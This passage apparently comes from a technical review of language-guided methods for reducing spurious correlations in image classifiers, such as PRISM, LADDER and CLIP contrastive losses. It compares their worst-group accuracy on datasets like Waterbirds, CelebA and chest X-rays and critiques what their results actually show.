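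The paper also shows Grad-CAM maps for a few pictures. The plain network's maps highlight hair or background, while those of the guided networks highlight faces and birds. Without scores for the whole test set, these examples don't show how often the maps moved, and they can't establish that the networks now rely on the bird. The maps are probably also very coarse. The paper's parameter counts imply that the last feature map in the CelebA network has only 4 × 4 cells, too few to separate hair from face.

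Some useful controls on Skewed-CelebA test whether language is responsible for the gains.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 61.3 ± 1.2 |
| Explicit, real descriptions | 72.1 ± 1.3 |
| Explicit, class names only | 70.0 ± 0.4 |
| Explicit, shuffled descriptions | 68.9 ± 1.2 |
| Explicit, language model with random weights | 67.3 ± 1.4 |
| Implicit, real language layers | 75.9 ± 1.8 |
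| Implicit, the same weights in scrambled order | 70.9 ± 0.1 |
| Implicit, random weights | 57.4 ± 8.1 |
| Implicit, no language layers | 62.3 ± 2.8 |

Gowda and colleagues conclude that the explicit version's gains come from the meaning of the text. This fits the results on ordinary CIFAR-10, where shuffling the descriptions lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 93.1%. On the portraits, however, shuffled descriptions kept 70% of the gain. If shuffling swapped the two descriptions, the target table did not change, and the remaining three-point difference would be noise. The learning rates also differed (0.1 for plain training, 0.03 for the explicit version). In the implicit version, scrambled weights kept about two thirds of the gain while random weights lost all of it, so much of the benefit may come from the scale of the trained weights rather than anything they encode about language.

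### Moving an image between two texts

CLIP offers a more direct route because it places images and text in the same space. Suppose this space has two dimensions, the first for bird content and the second for water content. The text "bird" is at (1, 0) and "water" is at (0, 1). A second class, "boat", is at (0.28, 0.96), since most boats are on water. The score for a class is the cosine similarity between the image and the class text.

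A picture of a bird on a lake is at (0.6, 0.8). It scores 0.60 for "bird" and 0.94 for "boat", so the classifier calls it a boat. A loss that pulls the image v towards "bird" and pushes it away from "water" is

$$L = v\cdot t_{\text{water}} - v\cdot t_{\text{bird}}.$$

One gradient step of size 0.5 adds (0.5, −0.5) to the image, which moves it to (1.1, 0.3), or (0.96, 0.26) after rescaling to length 1. The image now scores 0.96 for "bird" and 0.52 for "boat", so the classifier labels it correctly.

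Training changes the weights that produce the vectors, so other images' vectors move too. If an image that matched "boat" exactly moved the same way, it would score higher for "bird" (0.86) than for "boat" (0.73), because moving away from "water" removes information needed to recognize boats.

Real embeddings behave a little like this. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times and compared each composite's vector with the sum of the object and background vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a CLIP transformer and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model, compared with 0.72–0.75 for similar networks trained on labels. Part of this similarity may arise only because these models place all natural images within a narrow cone, where any two vectors are fairly similar.

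### Contrastive language losses since 2023

An early method of this kind is from Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*. They kept CLIP's encoders frozen and trained only the final layers that project images and text into the shared space. Their losses all have the same form. For a vector z, a matching vector z⁺ from the same group, and temperature τ, the loss is

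$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle z,\,z^+\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{same group}}e^{\langle z,\,z_p\rangle/\tau}+\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{other groups}}e^{\langle z,\,z_q\rangle/\tau}}.$$

The loss is small when z is close to its own group and far from the others. The contrastive language loss groups sentences by class, and the spurious language loss groups them by both class and background, so "waterbird on land" and "waterbird on water" are separate groups. The full objective adds both language losses to CLIP's ordinary loss and a similar loss on images.

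The paper's abstract reports worst-group gains of 23 and 32 points over plain training. Its results also include ordinary CLIP fine-tuning, which pairs each image with a sentence that names its class but not the background. The map score below measures how well the Grad-CAM map for the correct class fits the bird's box, compared with the maps for other classes.

| Method | ResNet-50, worst group | ResNet-50, map score | Transformer, worst group | Transformer, map score |
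|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 44.9% | 0.479 | 34.0% | 0.551 |
| Plain training | 54.4% | 0.139 | 58.1% | 0.680 |
| Ordinary CLIP fine-tuning | 77.1% | 0.128 | 89.7% | 0.697 |
| With the spurious language loss | 77.5% | 0.499 | 89.7% | 0.711 |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from ordinary fine-tuning. The extra losses improved the ResNet's maps a great deal but raised its worst-group accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the better maps are not evidence of a better classifier. Yang and colleagues also tried to stop CLIP from relying on the baby to recognise baby pacifiers. Their method raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 96.2%, but plain training on the same images also reached 96.2%.

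Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, use no images for training. A language model receives the class names, lists likely spurious features and writes scene descriptions that combine every class with every feature. PRISM then learns a linear map P for CLIP's vectors. With u for a description's vector after the map, the loss averages two kinds of term:

$$\underbrace{1-\langle u,u'\rangle}_{\text{same class, different background}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\max\big(0,\;\langle u,u'\rangle-m\big)}_{\text{different class, same background}}.$$

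PRISM therefore pulls "waterbird on land" and "waterbird on water" together, whereas the 2023 spurious loss pushed them apart. At test time, PRISM applies the same map P to images. It raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.4% to 84.2%. A simpler variant, PRISM-mini, which removes the directions of the listed features from every vector, reached 69.5%.

Text can also help by exposing the shortcut. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, delete the directions of the class names instead. If Z contains the text vectors of the class names as rows, the remaining part of an image vector x is

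$$\big(I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z\big)\,x.$$

A classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on the background, so its mistakes help identify the mismatched images. Zhu and colleagues then train a corrected classifier that gives these images more influence. With CLIP's ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.3%, compared with 81.6% without the text-based deletion step. The step helped far more on a task of recognising blond hair, where gender is the spurious feature, raising worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 91.1%. Using true group labels resulted in 91.5%.

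*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) also recovers the missing group labels from text. It matches each image to descriptions of the possible spurious features, then gives more weight to the groups that the model misclassifies.

### LADDER: naming what a classifier gets wrong

Most of these methods need a person or a language model to name the spurious feature. LADDER (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) instead derives it from the errors of an already trained classifier, which need not be a CLIP model.

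1. A learned map π converts the classifier's internal vector Φ(x) for each validation image into CLIP's shared space.
2. For one class, the program averages the converted vectors of the images that the classifier gets right and subtracts the average for those it gets wrong:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}}\,\pi(\Phi(x)) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\,\pi(\Phi(x)).$$

3. It retrieves the 200 sentences whose text vectors fit Δ best, or 100 for medical images. For photographs, the sentences are captions from a captioning model. For waterbirds, they mention docks, boats and the ocean.
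4. GPT-4o reads these sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. It also writes several test sentences for each attribute.
5. The program scores each image by its similarity to an attribute's test sentences. If the error rate among low-scoring images is at least 10% above the rate for the whole class, the attribute counts as a likely bias.
6. For each attribute, the program labels held-out images as having it or lacking it, selects a balanced set and retrains only the classifier's last layer. This gives one last layer per attribute. For a new image, LADDER uses the one whose attribute scores highest.

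On chest X-rays, the classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs when a chest tube was present and 31% when it was not. Chest tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so a classifier that relies on them misses the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. LADDER identified this shortcut, and also found that the bird classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds but only 68.6% of other waterbirds.

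The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the medical images, the worst group is patients with the condition but without the shortcut.

| Dataset | Plain training | Group DRO | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 62.2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 60.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Mammograms, cancer | 69.8 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
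| Mammograms, abnormalities | 45.6 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

Unlike LADDER, DFR uses true group labels. LADDER's 3.2-point lead on Waterbirds is hard to interpret, because Roder and Schweighofer got 90.7% from DFR on the same dataset. The leads on the medical images are larger. Ghosh and colleagues also applied their correction to groups of errors found by two clustering methods, and LADDER's groups gave better results on every dataset. This is decent evidence that the named attributes improve results beyond what the retraining does alone.

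Results depend on the quality of the text. Replacing captions from the captioning model BLIP with captions from GPT-4o raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.4% to 93.1%. On the chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than generated descriptions. The balancing step also needs held-out images in which the shortcut fails, and LADDER can't supply these if every waterbird is on water.

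### Biases that share pixels with the object

A mask can't separate age from gender in a face, but text might, because "old" and "young" can differ in one direction of the embedding space and "man" and "woman" in another.

The best test is in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026). In one of its datasets, BFFHQ, the task is to predict the age of a person in a portrait, and a demographic attribute is the shortcut. Used directly, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. PRISM raised this to 87.6%, but RoboShot, another method that removes directions suggested by a language model, lowered it to 2.8%. PRISM also helped when a simple classifier was trained on CLIP's vectors and only 0.5% of the training images broke the shortcut (83.2%, compared with 78.0% without PRISM). A method can still remove a shortcut that shares pixels with the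 feature being predicted, but the results depend heavily on how it does so.

On Tinted-CIFAR10, Gowda and colleagues raised accuracy by only two points, to 18.5%, which is still close to the 10% expected from guessing. Their text described the classes, and nothing in the method identified the tint as a feature to ignore.

Some biases can be found using the records kept with an image. Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER's language model the records that accompany mammograms, and it identified four attributes linked to accuracy: the patient's age, breast implants, the angle of the view and the way the file stores brightness. The classifier was 19.5 points more accurate for patients over 70, and its accuracy differed by 10 points between images stored with opposite brightness conventions. Neither gap proves that the classifier uses a shortcut. Cancers in older patients, for example, may be easier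 to see.

### When the text does not separate the features

The words for the intended and the spurious feature have to correspond to different directions in the model. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports this for birds and backgrounds. Its model classifies Waterbirds images using only scores for named concepts. Keeping only the bird-related concepts and retraining raised accuracy on the two mismatched groups by 10.1 and 6.4 points. When the background concepts were instead deleted from a trained linear classifier without retraining, it gave the same answer for every image. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), removing background concepts from CLIP's vectors improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

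UrbanCars is a harder, two-class vehicle dataset with two spurious features, the background and an object placed beside the vehicle. Mertia and colleagues ran a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors and measured its accuracy on the worst group of vehicles for which both features are misleading.

| Treatment of CLIP's vectors | Features named by a language model | Features named correctly by an expert |
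|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.2% | 17.7% |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 21.0% |

With no treatment, the same classifier scored 38.7%. The language model couldn't guess the added object from the class names, because that pairing was an artefact of how the dataset was made. Correct text closed only part of the gap. Mertia and colleagues note that the text directions for the two features overlap, with a cosine of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. That can't be the whole explanation, since PRISM-mini deletes every named direction at once. Their other suggestion, that the deletion removes information about the class, seems more likely. In the two-dimensional example, if the text "water" were at (0.6, 0.8), deleting its direction would reduce the vector for the picture of the bird on the lake to zero.

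Correct names can still be useful. FairerCLIP, which is given the names of the spurious features and also learns from images, reached 58.1% when it classified images by their similarity to text.

Mertia and colleagues' own method uses no text. It looks for pairs of training images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a spurious feature, compared with 18.1% of all different-class pairs. Learning a linear map that pushes the paired images apart while keeping each class together gave 81.2%. The method couldn't find such pairs in Waterbirds-100, because no landbird there shares a type of background with a waterbird.

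They also retested PRISM on ordinary Waterbirds, using a higher-resolution version of CLIP. PRISM's worst-group accuracy was 67.9%, compared with 84.2% in the original paper. An untreated classifier trained on the same vectors got 73.7%.

The text model may have the same bias as the image model. Molahasani and colleagues had CLIP classify written descriptions of birds in various places instead of photographs. Accuracy on the two mismatched combinations of bird and place was 41.9% and 33.1% for the descriptions, and 38.3% and 87.6% for the images. They take this as support for correcting images through text, since both kinds of input show the bias. But the biases don't match closely, since accuracy on the second combination was much higher for images than for descriptions.

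PRISM's accuracy also depends on the language model. On the blond-hair task, its worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. CLIP scored 72.8% without any correction, so using suggestions from the DeepSeek or Llama model lowered accuracy.

Single words can be ambiguous even without a planted shortcut. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 cases in which CLIP confidently matched an ImageNet class name to the wrong thing, such as matching "crane" to the machine when the class was the bird. CLIP used with text prompts resisted spurious features better than a linear classifier trained on its image vectors, but it performed much worse with ambiguous words and with writing inside the image.

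One way to limit the bias inherited from a text model is to use less information from it. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* uses CLIP only for the broad category "bird", which is the same for both classes and so gives the network no information about which birds belong on water. The method's worst-group accuracy was 84.4% on Waterbirds-95 and 79.7% on Waterbirds-100, compared with 70.2% and 48.8% for CLIP with standard fine-tuning.
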